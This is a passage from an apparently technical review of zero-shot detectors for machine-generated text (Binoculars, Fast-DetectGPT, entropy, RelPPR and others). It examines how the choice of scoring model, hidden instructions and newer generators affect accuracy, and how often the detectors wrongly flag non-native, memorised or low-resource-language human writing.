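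Whether the generator was continuing raw text or answering a request may matter more than length or score. Most of the nine models in the news experiment continued raw text and sampled fairly unlikely tokens, and other models assigned the results lower likelihood than human news. Chatbots answering a request tend to use words to which many models assign high probability, which would explain why likelihood under a mismatched model reached 0.91 or more on posts by OpenAI's models scored with the Llamas, but only 0.42 on the news continuations. Even so, detection depended heavily on the scoring model for Wang and colleagues' texts, which also came from a chatbot following instructions.

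The prompt used to generate a text can affect detection more than whether the scoring model matches the generator. Likelihood computed with Llama 3 8B itself classified 93% of texts correctly when the model wrote posts from a description, but only 65% when it paraphrased human posts. For posts written from a description, scoring with a related 1-billion-parameter model instead lowered the AUROC by only 0.01. No study has varied the score, length, generator and prompt one at a time, so it remains uncertain how much each contributes to the disagreement.

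### Routing each text to a scoring model

If different generators need different scoring models, a detector could choose one for each text. Sun and colleagues built DetectRouter, which chooses from ten open scoring models. Each scoring model has ten reference points in a vector space. A separate language model turns the text into a vector in the same space, and the router picks the scoring model with the closest reference point.

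The router first learns to recognise which model in the pool wrote a text, using 30,000 texts by those models. Every scoring model in the pool then scores the MIRAGE texts, and the router learns to predict which model will give the highest scores.

Llama 3 8B was consistently the best single scoring model in the pool. Compared with using it alone, routing raised Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC from 0.810 to 0.909 on the EvoBench benchmark and from 0.697 to 0.779 on the MAGE benchmark. Routing helped most on text from commercial models. The AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.943 on GPT-4o's text, but only from 0.803 to 0.808 on Llama 2's.

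Sun and colleagues also report a relative gain of 139% for entropy on EvoBench, from 0.375 to 0.897. Much of that gain comes from the low starting point, since reversing the score would have given 0.625.

The router doesn't seem to work by finding a model related to the generator. The first training stage teaches it to do that, but after this stage its AUROC on EvoBench was 0.729, worse than using Llama 3 for every text. On MAGE's texts generated by EleutherAI models, full routing raised the AUROC only from 0.581 to 0.598, although the pool contains three EleutherAI models.

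Some of the gain may come from the training texts. Sun and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the second-stage texts. The one in their main comparison, built on Llama 3, reached 0.739 on MAGE, but one in an appendix, built on DeepSeek 7B, reached 0.776, practically the same as routing. The DeepSeek classifier reached 0.793 on EvoBench, where routing was still clearly better.

### Fine-tuning on the generator's text

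A monitor can also change the scoring model. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DALD*, fine-tuned open models on 5,000 prompts and responses from a chatbot. The training raises the probability of the responses and ignores the prompts. It requires only the chatbot's text, not its probabilities. The table shows the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT on text by Claude 3 Opus, before and after tuning.

| Scoring model | Biomedical answers | News | Stories |
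|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.888 → 0.942 | 0.913 → 0.977 | 0.924 → 0.996 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.776 → 0.910 | 0.939 → 0.989 | 0.883 → 0.997 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.890 → 0.900 | 0.983 → 0.985 | 0.945 → 0.952 |

Tuning helps the two Llama models a lot and GPT-Neo hardly at all. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper gives three different values, 0.942, 0.963 and 0.994, in three tables for the tuned Llama 2 on biomedical answers by Claude.

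The most informative test used a Llama 2 tuned only on GPT-4's text. It scored 0.988 on Claude's biomedical answers, 0.999 on its news and 0.998 on its stories. Tuning on Claude's own text gave 0.994, 0.999 and 0.999, so GPT-4's text was nearly as good. Zeng and colleagues suggest that closed models have similar distributions. If so, the scoring model needs to resemble chatbot writing in general, and resembling the particular chatbot adds little. However, GPT-4 and Claude 3 date from 2023 and 2024, and both were continuing the same kinds of human passage.

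### Correcting the probabilities with stored examples

*kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the scoring model's predictions without changing the model. The method uses a collection of text written by the generator or by similar models. For every position in that text, it stores the scoring model's internal representation of the preceding text together with the token that came next. To score a new text, it finds the stored contexts most similar to the context at each position. It weights the tokens that followed them by similarity to form a second next-token distribution, then mixes this with the scoring model's own.

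Suppose the scoring model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/8, or 3 bits of surprisal. If 7/8 of the weight in the stored examples is on that token, an equal mixture gives it a probability of 1/2, or 1 bit. A pattern typical of the generator can therefore count as predictable even when the scoring model alone gives it a low probability. The mixture gives the stored examples more weight when they are close to the current context. The method also sets a floor under the log-probabilities so that a few very unlikely tokens can't dominate the score.

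Wong and colleagues tested this on text by eight commercial models. With Binoculars, which used the same pair of Falcon models before and after the repair, the average AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.990. It rose most for text by Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 0.920 to 0.975. These gains include the effect of the floor. With Fast-DetectGPT, the average rose from 0.893 to 0.954, but the unrepaired version used GPT-J and GPT-Neo while the repaired one used the two Falcons, so the gain may be due to the change of models rather than the repair.

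Their test of Zeng and colleagues' fine-tuning has the same problem. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.923 with a tuned Llama 2, better than with the untuned GPT-J and GPT-Neo. But Binoculars averaged 0.866 with a tuned Llama 2, far below its 0.974 with the untuned Falcons, so a good untuned pair can evidently beat a tuned one.

Wong and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error of the stored-example distribution, but one of its terms grows with vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 equally weighted examples, that term exceeds 4,000, while two distributions can differ by at most 2 on the measure they use. Like the mismatch bound, this bound gives no guarantee about detection in practice.

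### Training on a specialised field

*DivScore* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses medical and legal text, where human and machine writing may be equally unfamiliar to general models. It fine-tunes a general model on questions and answers about the field, written by a large model such as DeepSeek-R1. The detection score is the tuned model's entropy divided by the cross-entropy between the general and the tuned model. A low value points to machine text.

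They justify the tuning with a theorem that AUROC rises with KL(h‖m) − KL(q‖m), where h, m and q again stand for human writers, the generator and the scoring model. This difference is largest when the scoring model is identical to the generator. In the two-token language, however, scoring with (0.7, 0.3) gives a smaller difference than scoring with the generator but the same AUROC, so the difference can't be a reliable measure of how well a scoring model detects machine text.

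DivScore still had an average AUROC of 0.997, against 0.854 for Binoculars, on two medical and two legal collections with text generated by GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. On GPT-4o's versions of texts from one of the legal collections, DivScore had an AUROC of 0.989 and Binoculars 0.385.

Knowledge of the field may have little to do with this. On GPT-4o's text in the two legal collections, a version tuned only on medical material scored 0.992 and 0.993, about as good as the 0.987 and 0.995 of the version tuned on law. A simpler explanation is that tuning made the model more like a chatbot, as in Zeng and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 and Claude. The formula also differs from the one Binoculars uses, so tuning may not account for the whole gain.

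### Comparing with fixed references

*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) introduces SurpMark, a method that tolerates a mismatch between the scoring model and the generator. SurpMark sorts tokens into a few levels by how unlikely they are under the scoring model and counts how often one level follows another. It then compares these counts with two fixed sets of counts, one from human texts and one from machine texts.

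Because the same scoring model processes the references and the new text, an error that affects all of them equally needn't change the result. For example, if the model assigns low probability to every legal term, it will also do so in the legal texts among the human references. But references made with one scoring model don't suit another, so a monitor that switches models has to recompute both sets. TRACE works similarly, and its unstable results with three to five books suggest that small reference sets are risky.

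None of these five repairs needs the generator's probabilities. They differ in what a monitor has to know or collect beforehand.

| Repair | What the monitor needs | Must it know the generator? |
|---|---|---|
| Routing (DetectRouter) | Text by every model in the pool, plus human text and text by other models, scored by the whole pool | No, but the training texts should include similar generators |
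| Fine-tuning (DALD) | A few thousand chatbot responses | No, if another chatbot writes similarly |
| Stored examples (kNNProxy) | Text by the generator or similar models, ideally on the same subjects | Roughly |
| Field-specific tuning (DivScore) | Questions and answers on the field, written by a strong model | No |
| Fixed references (SurpMark) | Human and machine texts, processed by the chosen scoring model | No, but the machine texts should be representative |

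## Do scoring models keep working as generators change?

A monitor may keep the same scoring model for years while companies replace their chatbots every few months. With its original pair of 2023 models, Binoculars is still fairly good at ranking text from much newer generators as more machine-like than human text, but at a low false-positive rate it often catches very little of the machine text. Switching to newer scoring models doesn't reliably help. In one large comparison, newer models made Binoculars worse but made detection by entropy alone much better.

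### Text written to an instruction

Wang and colleagues compared plain continuations with text written on request, using seven datasets that cover news, encyclopedia articles, stories, and general and biomedical questions. The generator received a human opening or a question, either on its own or within a request, such as "continue this text for about 150 words". The detectors were not given the request. Each human text was as long as its machine counterpart, about 170 to 200 tokens in most datasets and about 33 in the biomedical one.

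In the main experiment, the base and instruct versions of Qwen3.5-2B scored text that five recent generators had written on request. The average AUROC was 0.599 for Binoculars, 0.588 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.812 for plain entropy. Binoculars ranged from 0.436 on text by OLMo 3 7B to 0.718 on text by Mistral Small 4, which has 119 billion parameters. Binoculars reached only 0.618 on text by Qwen3.5-35B, a larger model from the same family as its scoring models. The implicit reward score averaged 0.761, with about 0.89 on text by Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 and at most 0.70 on the rest.

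The request itself accounts for part of the failure. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.715 when OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct continued bare openings, but 0.515, barely better than guessing, when the same model responded to requests. AUROC fell on all seven datasets, with drops ranging from 0.10 on encyclopedia articles from WikiText to 0.28 on stories.

### Why the two-model scores lose their signal

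Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both flag text whose log-perplexity is well below its cross-perplexity. Wang and colleagues split the cross-perplexity of the models q and p into two parts, both averaged along the text:

cross-perplexity = entropy of q + KL(q‖p)

The entropy is high when q spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and the divergence is high when the two models' predictions differ greatly. Requests lowered the cross-perplexity of machine text but left its log-perplexity almost unchanged. The table illustrates the consequences with invented numbers, in bits per token.

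| Text | Entropy of q | KL(q‖p) | Cross-perplexity | Log-perplexity | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Machine, no request | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Machine, with request | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

With the request, Fast-DetectGPT's difference and Binoculars' ratio for machine text both move close to their human values, so they separate the two kinds of text less well. Likelihood works as well as before, because the log-perplexity of the machine text is still 1 bit below that of the human text. Entropy works better, because the gap between human and machine text grows from 0.4 bits to 0.8.

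Different parts of the cross-perplexity fell on different datasets. Both parts fell on XSum, a news collection. On the other news collection and on WikiText, the main change was that the two models agreed more, while on Wikipedia passages from SQuAD and on general questions, it was that q became more certain. On stories, the scores got worse because log-perplexity rose instead. Wang and colleagues attribute this rise to the hidden prompt, which led to more varied stories.

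The earlier algebra for Fast-DetectGPT showed that the baseline cancels out between human and machine text when comparing the next token after the same preceding text. Over a whole passage, the preceding text also differs, because the writer produced it. The scoring models may predict the next token with more confidence after a chatbot's sentences than after a person's, in which case the baseline differs between the two and no longer cancels out.

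This diagnosis doesn't establish why the scoring models became more certain. One possible reason is that chatbots answer in a regular style that other models can easily predict, while the content still depends on a request the detector doesn't have. The diagnosis also covers only one generator, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct.

### Nine scoring models on one generator's text

The main result, that entropy beats the two-model detectors, depends on using Qwen3.5-2B to score the text. Wang and colleagues also scored OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct's texts with eight other choices of scoring model. The table gives AUROC averaged over the seven datasets. RelPPR, their own score, measures peaks in entropy.

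| Scoring model | Entropy | Likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | RelPPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.837 | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.521 | 0.887 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.847 | 0.814 | 0.513 | 0.526 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.456 | 0.472 | 0.826 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.507 | 0.683 | 0.805 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.765 | 0.720 | 0.301 | 0.523 | 0.804 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.230 | 0.652 | 0.804 |
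| Ministral 3 8B | 0.788 | 0.772 | 0.625 | 0.642 | 0.835 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.761 | 0.671 | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.759 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.414 | 0.526 | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.602 |

With the original Falcon-7B from 2023, Binoculars reaches 0.827 and entropy falls to 0.414. With each of the eight newer choices of scoring model, entropy leads Binoculars by at least 0.11. Every row uses the same texts, so the change in ranking comes from the scoring model alone.

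If each method uses its best scoring model, entropy leads Binoculars by only 0.02 (0.847 against 0.827), compared with 0.32 when both use Qwen3.5-2B. The result therefore doesn't show that two-model detectors in general fail on instructed text. Falcon-7B is the default for Binoculars, so someone who ran the published detector unchanged would have seen it work tolerably well. But a monitor can't count on choosing the best scoring model, and the table covers only one of the five generators.

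Entropy's AUROC of 0.414 under Falcon-7B means that machine text tends to have slightly higher entropy than human text under that model. Under the other models, it tends to have lower entropy. Mitchell et al. and Wang et al. made opposite assumptions about which has higher entropy, perhaps partly because they used different scoring models.

The formulas suggest why the ranking of entropy and Binoculars reverses. Entropy works when the scoring model's next-token predictions are much more certain on machine text than on human text. That certainty also lowers the cross-perplexity of machine text, which moves its Binoculars score toward the human range. If Falcon-7B's predictions are about equally uncertain on both kinds of text, entropy provides no signal, but the cross-perplexity of machine text stays high, so its actual words look predictable by comparison. This is an inference from the AUROC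 figures, because the published breakdown of cross-perplexity doesn't include Falcon-7B.

In most of the table, the scoring model's family matters more than its size. Moving from Qwen3.5 2B to 9B changes no score by more than 0.024, while changing family can change the Binoculars score by more than 0.3. Fast-DetectGPT with Gemma 4 is an exception, as its score falls from 0.507 with the 12B model to 0.230 with the 31B model. The Gemma 26B and Qwen 35B models differ from others in their families in design as well as size, because they are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

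### Measuring peaks in entropy

RelPPR (relative peak prominence rate) uses the order of the entropy values as well as their average. It rests on a hypothesis from psycholinguistics that people spread information fairly evenly through what they write. Language models, by contrast, concentrate their uncertainty at a few points where the text could branch, such as the choice of a connective like "however", and the text between those points is predictable.

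The calculation needs one scoring model and one pass over the text:

1. Compute the entropy at each token.
2. Find the peaks, which are the tokens whose entropy is higher than that of both neighbours.
3. From each peak, go left and right until the entropy exceeds the peak or the text ends, and note the lowest value on each side. The peak's prominence is its height above the higher of these two low points.
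4. Add up the prominences and divide by the number of tokens.
5. Divide the result by the text's average entropy.

Suppose the entropies along a five-token text are 1, 3, 2, 5 and 1 bits. The peak of 3 lies between low points of 1 and 2, so its prominence is 1, its height above the higher of the two. The peak of 5 lies between two low points of 1, so its prominence is 4. The prominences add up to 5, or 1 per token, and dividing by the average entropy of 2.4 bits gives a score of 0.42. A smoother text with entropies of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 has the same average entropy but scores only 0.17, so the first text is more machine-like by RelPPR.

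In the main experiment with Qwen3.5-2B, RelPPR averaged 0.871 over the five generators, 0.059 higher than entropy. On the short biomedical answers, however, it scored 0.563 and entropy scored 0.703. Without the division by average entropy, the peak measure reached only 0.597, so RelPPR depends less on peaks than its name suggests and relies heavily on machine text having low entropy under the scoring model.

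That reliance may explain why RelPPR drops to 0.602 with Falcon-7B, the model with which entropy itself stops working. RelPPR ranks first with seven of the nine scoring models, which supports Wang and colleagues' claim that it transfers well among recent models, but it still needs a suitable scoring model.

### Matched scoring restores the two-model detectors

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with each generator scoring its own text. For methods that need two models, they paired the generator with its base version. They left out Mistral Small 4, which has no published base version. The table shows the average AUROC over the other four generators.

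| Score | Mismatched, Qwen3.5-2B | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Likelihood | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Binoculars | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Implicit reward | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| RelPPR | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The detectors still don't receive the request, yet Binoculars gains 0.33. So a hidden instruction is not enough to defeat it, and the harm depends on which models do the scoring. Wang and colleagues explain that the generator assigns high probability to its own text and its base version assigns less, which restores the difference between the two models' predictions. RelPPR falls instead and ends up below plain likelihood.

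Matched scoring doesn't work well for every combination of detector and generator. Fast-DetectGPT reached only 0.466 on Gemma 4's own text, while Binoculars reached 0.949 with the same two models. But Binoculars reached only 0.779 on text by Qwen3.5-35B.

### Old scoring models and newer generators

Hans and colleagues saw signs of trouble soon after they built Binoculars. In March 2024, they sent prompts from Open Orca, a public collection of instructions and answers, to two commercial models. Binoculars missed 75 of GPT-4's 129 texts, or 58%, but only 4 of 129 by Gemini 1.0 Pro. It had missed about 10% of the older GPT-4 answers already in the collection. The 58% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between the older and newer GPT-4 answers. GPT-4's answers had probably changed in some way, but the Gemini result shows that newer text isn't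 always harder to detect.

*On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, tracked the decline over more model generations. Four OpenAI and four Anthropic models wrote texts from titles, summaries or story prompts. The table shows the share of the OpenAI models' texts that Binoculars detected at a 1% false-positive rate, with the AUROC in brackets.

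| Generator | Academic | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 62% (0.99) | 41% (0.99) | 99% (0.99) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0% (0.88) | 1% (0.97) | 40% (0.98) |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 0% (0.93) | 9% (0.85) | 27% (0.91) |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 0% (0.80) | 11% (0.95) | 30% (0.97) |

Detection of text by Anthropic's models got worse overall, but not with every release. The share of academic text detected fell from 49% for Claude 3 Opus to 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5–6% for the next two releases. The share of stories detected fell from 94% to 62% over three releases, then rose to 81% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

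Most of this doesn't show up in the AUROC figures. Binoculars has an AUROC of 0.93 on GPT-4.1's academic texts, yet it catches practically none of them. The thesis is therefore compatible with the table of nine scoring models. Falcon-7B's AUROC of 0.827 on OLMo's text is within the range that David found for the newer OpenAI models, and it doesn't show that Binoculars would catch much of OLMo's text at a 1% false-positive rate.

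David suggests that newer models write text whose statistics are closer to those of human writing. That can explain only part of the decline, because a classifier he trained on each generator's text caught at least 95% of it at the same false-positive rate. The texts therefore still differ from human writing in ways that Binoculars doesn't detect. He also suggests that GPT-3.5 resembles the Falcon models more than later chatbots do, but he doesn't test this. Hidden requests can't explain the decline on their own, because GPT-3.5 received requests too.

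Other evidence suggests that the generator's age matters less than these results imply. *WaveDetect* (2026) compared successive versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Binoculars' average AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84 for each of the four, and it never changed by more than about 0.08 between versions of the same model. But versions of the same model differ less than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o do, and a detector's AUROC can stay stable even when its detection rate at low false-positive rates collapses.

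How a chatbot is used can also matter more than its age. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite scientific abstracts. At a 1% false-positive rate, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by every version, including the oldest. The rewrites probably keep too much of the human original for these scores to work, whichever model produces them.

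Nakajima and Mizuno also trained classifiers on each company's earlier models and tested them on the next release. These classifiers learn from labelled examples instead of using a scoring model's probabilities, but their results show how unevenly generators change. They caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of 20 new versions, but only 27% of those by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. These two models' vocabulary had changed the most from their companies' earlier versions. A detector can therefore work on several releases in a row and still fail on the next.

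### Why might an older scoring model do better?

Falcon-7B's success on OLMo's text is surprising if scoring models work best on generators like themselves. Hans and colleagues speculate that Binoculars works on many generators because modern language models have similar designs and learn from web data collected at similar times. If so, newer scoring models should work better on newer generators. The decline in the Waterloo thesis fits this prediction, but Binoculars does best with the oldest of the nine scoring models in the table.

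One explanation is that Falcon-7B trained on less machine-written text. Its developers released it in 2023, when the web held less chatbot output than it does now. A newer model has probably trained on much more of it and could predict the next word in any chatbot's prose with more certainty. Its entropy on machine text would then be low, which helps the entropy score and hurts Binoculars, as the table shows. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation. A direct test would train two scoring models that differ only in whether their training data includes chatbot text, then compare them on the same passages.

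Falcon-7B may also work better with Binoculars because it is a weaker language model. Its size can't be the reason, since Qwen3.5-2B is smaller and does much worse, but its training could still have made it weaker. Newer models may also have seen more of the human texts in the benchmarks, which would make those texts look machine-made. However, most of these collections date from 2015 to 2019, so Falcon-7B could have seen them too. Testing on human texts written after all the scoring models had finished training would help to separate these explanations.

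Falcon-7B is the only model in the table from before 2024, so the relevant difference may not be age. Two other comparisons give little support for preferring old models. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), Binoculars scored 0.71 with GPT-2 from 2019, 0.73 with Falcon-7B and 0.77 with Llama 3.1 8B from 2024. *CrisisFake* tested five families of scoring models on short disaster posts written by a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Falcon-7B had the highest AUROC with Binoculars, but it was only 0.492, compared with 0.491 for the newer Gemma 2. At its published threshold, the Falcon pair flagged 1.8% of the machine posts and 1.4% of the human ones.

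## Whose writing does a scoring model wrongly flag?

A detector's false-positive rate is an average over many writers, and some are wrongly flagged much more often than others. Detectors that look for likely text flag human writing to which the scoring model assigns high probability. A text can get a high probability because the model's training data contained it, or because the data contained plenty of writing with the same vocabulary and phrasing.

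### Memorised text

Hans and colleagues used the default Falcon pair to score eleven texts that language models might have memorised. Three fell below the Binoculars threshold of 0.901, so the detector classified them as machine-written. The table shows those three and two that passed.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Binoculars score |
|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 0.81 |
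| Passage from the *Cosmos* series | 2.39 | 0.85 |
| Passage from a Harry Potter book | 2.59 | 0.97 |
| First chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* | 2.72 | 0.99 |

Fame alone doesn't cause a text to be flagged. Dickens's opening chapter is one of the best known in English, but its log-perplexity doesn't suggest that Falcon has memorised it. A larger model might have memorised it, so which classics are wrongly flagged probably depends on the scoring model. Memorisation is also a poor explanation for the *Cosmos* passage's log-perplexity, which is nearly the same as the Harry Potter passage's.

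Hans and colleagues reply that Binoculars detects text that a language model is likely to produce, including text it has memorised. They consider such flags acceptable for finding plagiarism, but perhaps not for removing machine text from a training collection. Their reply is consistent, but someone who checks a document usually wants to know who wrote it, not whether a model is likely to produce it. The ideal likelihood ratio wouldn't single out the Constitution, because people often reproduce it too.

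The reply also doesn't help people whose writing is simply typical. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that the success of purely likelihood-based detectors hints that "AI-ness" and typicality are entangled. If so, typical human writing will look machine-generated even when no model has seen it.

### Essays by people learning English

The best-known evidence of this comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). They collected 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum, and compared them with 88 essays by American eighth-graders. In March 2023 they ran both sets through seven detectors: Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and one from OpenAI.

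On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. (*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) mistakenly gives this 98% as a single detector's rate.) When scored with GPT-2 XL, the 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

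Liang and colleagues suspected that a limited vocabulary was the cause, so they asked ChatGPT to change the word choice in both sets. The table gives the average share of essays flagged.

| Essays | Original | After ChatGPT's changes | Change requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61% | 12% | Word choice of a native speaker |
| American eighth-graders | 5% | 57% | Simpler words, as if by a non-native speaker |

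Perplexity rose in the first case and fell in the second, as the explanation predicts. But ChatGPT edited all of these essays, so flagging them isn't clearly an error. The simplified American essays may have looked machine-written partly because ChatGPT had rewritten them. The TOEFL result is harder to explain this way, because the detectors flagged fewer of those essays after ChatGPT had edited them.

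The two sets differ in more than the writers' first language. The American writers were about 13 or 14, and they weren't preparing for a language test. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian text, argues that part of the gap between groups may come from the conditions in which they usually write, such as a formal register or a rigid template. Liang and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.035), and an author's country is a rough guide to their first language.

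Hans and colleagues found no such problem with Binoculars. They tested it on essays from EssayForum, a website where learners of English get help with academic writing, and on grammar-corrected versions of the same essays. Binoculars classified 99.67% of each set correctly. People wrote all the essays, so the false-positive rate was 0.33%.

This rate is impressive, but the matching results on the original and corrected essays show only that grammatical errors make little difference. Correcting an essay's grammar leaves most of its vocabulary unchanged, and Liang and colleagues suspected that vocabulary caused the false flags. The test also included no essays by native speakers.

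### Is it the scoring model, the score or the essays?

Liang and colleagues noted that most of their detectors relied on GPT-2, an old model, but the gap in predictability between TOEFL and American essays also appears with a newer one. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, rescored the same essays with Llama 3.2 1B and found an average log-perplexity of 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones. If both sets are roughly normally distributed, a random TOEFL essay is more predictable than a random American one about 80% of the time.

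When the gap between two groups of writers is small, the scoring model can still change which group gets the more machine-like scores. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, about a quarter of them English learners. Fast-DetectGPT gave learners slightly more machine-like scores on average than native speakers when it used GPT-Neo, but the reverse when it used Falcon-7B.

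Twelve of the 16 detectors showed some bias against learners, but the effect was both statistically significant and sizeable in only four, none of which was Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT. For Binoculars, learner status accounted for only 0.5% of what the regression explained about its errors. But the regression also included each essay's perplexity. If detectors flag learners because their essays have low perplexity, some of the bias would be counted as an effect of perplexity instead. Detectors also flagged non-White learners more often than White ones, a difference hidden by averages over all learners.

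In this large comparison, as in Hans and colleagues' work, Binoculars showed little bias against learners. A likely reason is that simple vocabulary lowers both the expected and the actual surprise, so much of the effect cancels in the ratio. If so, the choice of score matters more here than the choice of scoring model.

Detectors can also make these errors for reasons other than low perplexity. Al Ali and colleagues ran the TOEFL essays through Plagramme, a commercial detector, which wrongly flagged 23% of them and none of the American essays. Yet its output was almost uncorrelated with log-perplexity.

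GPTZero, whose detector was one of the seven in the original study, reports that version 5.0 flags none of the 91 TOEFL essays. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reports the same result for a detector trained on labelled examples, and a false-positive rate of 0.09% on 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities. The companies ran these tests themselves, and with no errors on only 91 essays, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The larger test is better evidence that learners' essays differ from machine text in ways that a suitable detector can find.

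The essays matter too, because learners' limited vocabulary makes their text more predictable, while their mistakes make it less so. Al Ali and colleagues found that mistakes had the larger effect in Czech, which has complicated word endings. Under Llama, essays by 450 learners averaged 3.48, compared with 3.19 for 450 essays by native schoolchildren. The gap between proficient learners and older pupils was smaller and not statistically significant, but each group had only 29 essays.

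Professional editing, which removes mistakes, can also make human writing look more like machine text. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers of English with versions that native speakers had edited. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from about 25% to just over 30%. It also moved likelihood, log-rank and entropy slightly closer to the values typical of machine text. ChatGPT's edits to the TOEFL essays had the opposite effect, probably because they enriched the vocabulary, whereas the human editors mainly corrected and smoothed the language.

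Park and colleagues' headline result, that false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% across 13 detectors, is weak evidence about the detectors, because the researchers converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 with preset formulas and flagged anything above 0.5. For likelihood, that cutoff flags any text with a log-perplexity below 5, which includes almost all competent prose.

Their formula for Binoculars flags high ratios, although low ratios indicate machine text. If they used this formula as published, the average score of 0.39 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.91, barely above the original threshold, so Binoculars as designed might flag a large share of these manuscripts. If the published formula merely has the wrong sign, the ratio is about 1.09, safely on the human side. The near-zero false-positive rate therefore doesn't show that Binoculars is fair to non-native academics.

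Text length may explain part of the disagreement. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. The same paper notes anecdotal reports that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI text, but no one has shown that their writing has low perplexity.

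The essays and the score seem to affect false flags more than the scoring model does. None of these studies ran Binoculars on the TOEFL essays, which would be a simple way to separate the effect of the essays from that of the score.

### Languages the scoring model knows poorly

A scoring model with little training data in a language makes the opposite error: it misses machine text. Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on ChatGPT's text in Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian and Arabic. They report that false positives stayed low in languages with little training data, but Binoculars missed much of the machine text in all four.

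"Spotting LLMs with Binoculars" presents the low false-positive rate as good for avoiding harm, and it does benefit the writers. But it doesn't show that the detector can recognise human writing in these languages, because Binoculars also classifies random strings of tokens as human, with an average score of about 1.35, compared with about 1 for real human text. Text that the scoring models can't predict tends to pass as human, whether or not a person wrote it.

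Hans and colleagues suggested that a pair of models with better knowledge of these languages would detect more machine text. In *VietBinoculars*, Nguyen and Akilesh (2025) tried this for Vietnamese by replacing the Falcon models with the base and chat versions of PhoGPT-4B, a Vietnamese model. The machine texts were continuations of news articles and of works by the novelist Vu Trong Phung. On three test sets not used to choose a threshold, the AUROC rose from about 0.76 to above 0.99.

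The new pair also needed new thresholds. Nguyen and Akilesh chose them on 82,690 news texts, half of them human.

| Threshold | Human news texts flagged | Machine news texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 3% | 95% |
| 0.86 | 2% | 94% |
| 0.70 | at most 0.06% | 45% |

The original threshold of 0.901 would have flagged at least 3% of the human texts, and probably more. A threshold strict enough to keep false positives very rare loses more than half of the detections, even with a scoring pair that suits the language. The human texts came from newspapers and one celebrated novelist, so the study doesn't show how often the new pair would wrongly flag writing by schoolchildren or people learning Vietnamese.

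### Technical and academic writing

Technical terms can make a text look either more human or more machine-like. A rare term such as "myocardial" is hard to predict, but the words around it may follow a fixed pattern, so that "infarction" is close to certain right after it. Wang and colleagues warn that their RelPPR score may wrongly flag human text more often when it is dense in such terms, because its entropy rises and falls much as it does in machine text.

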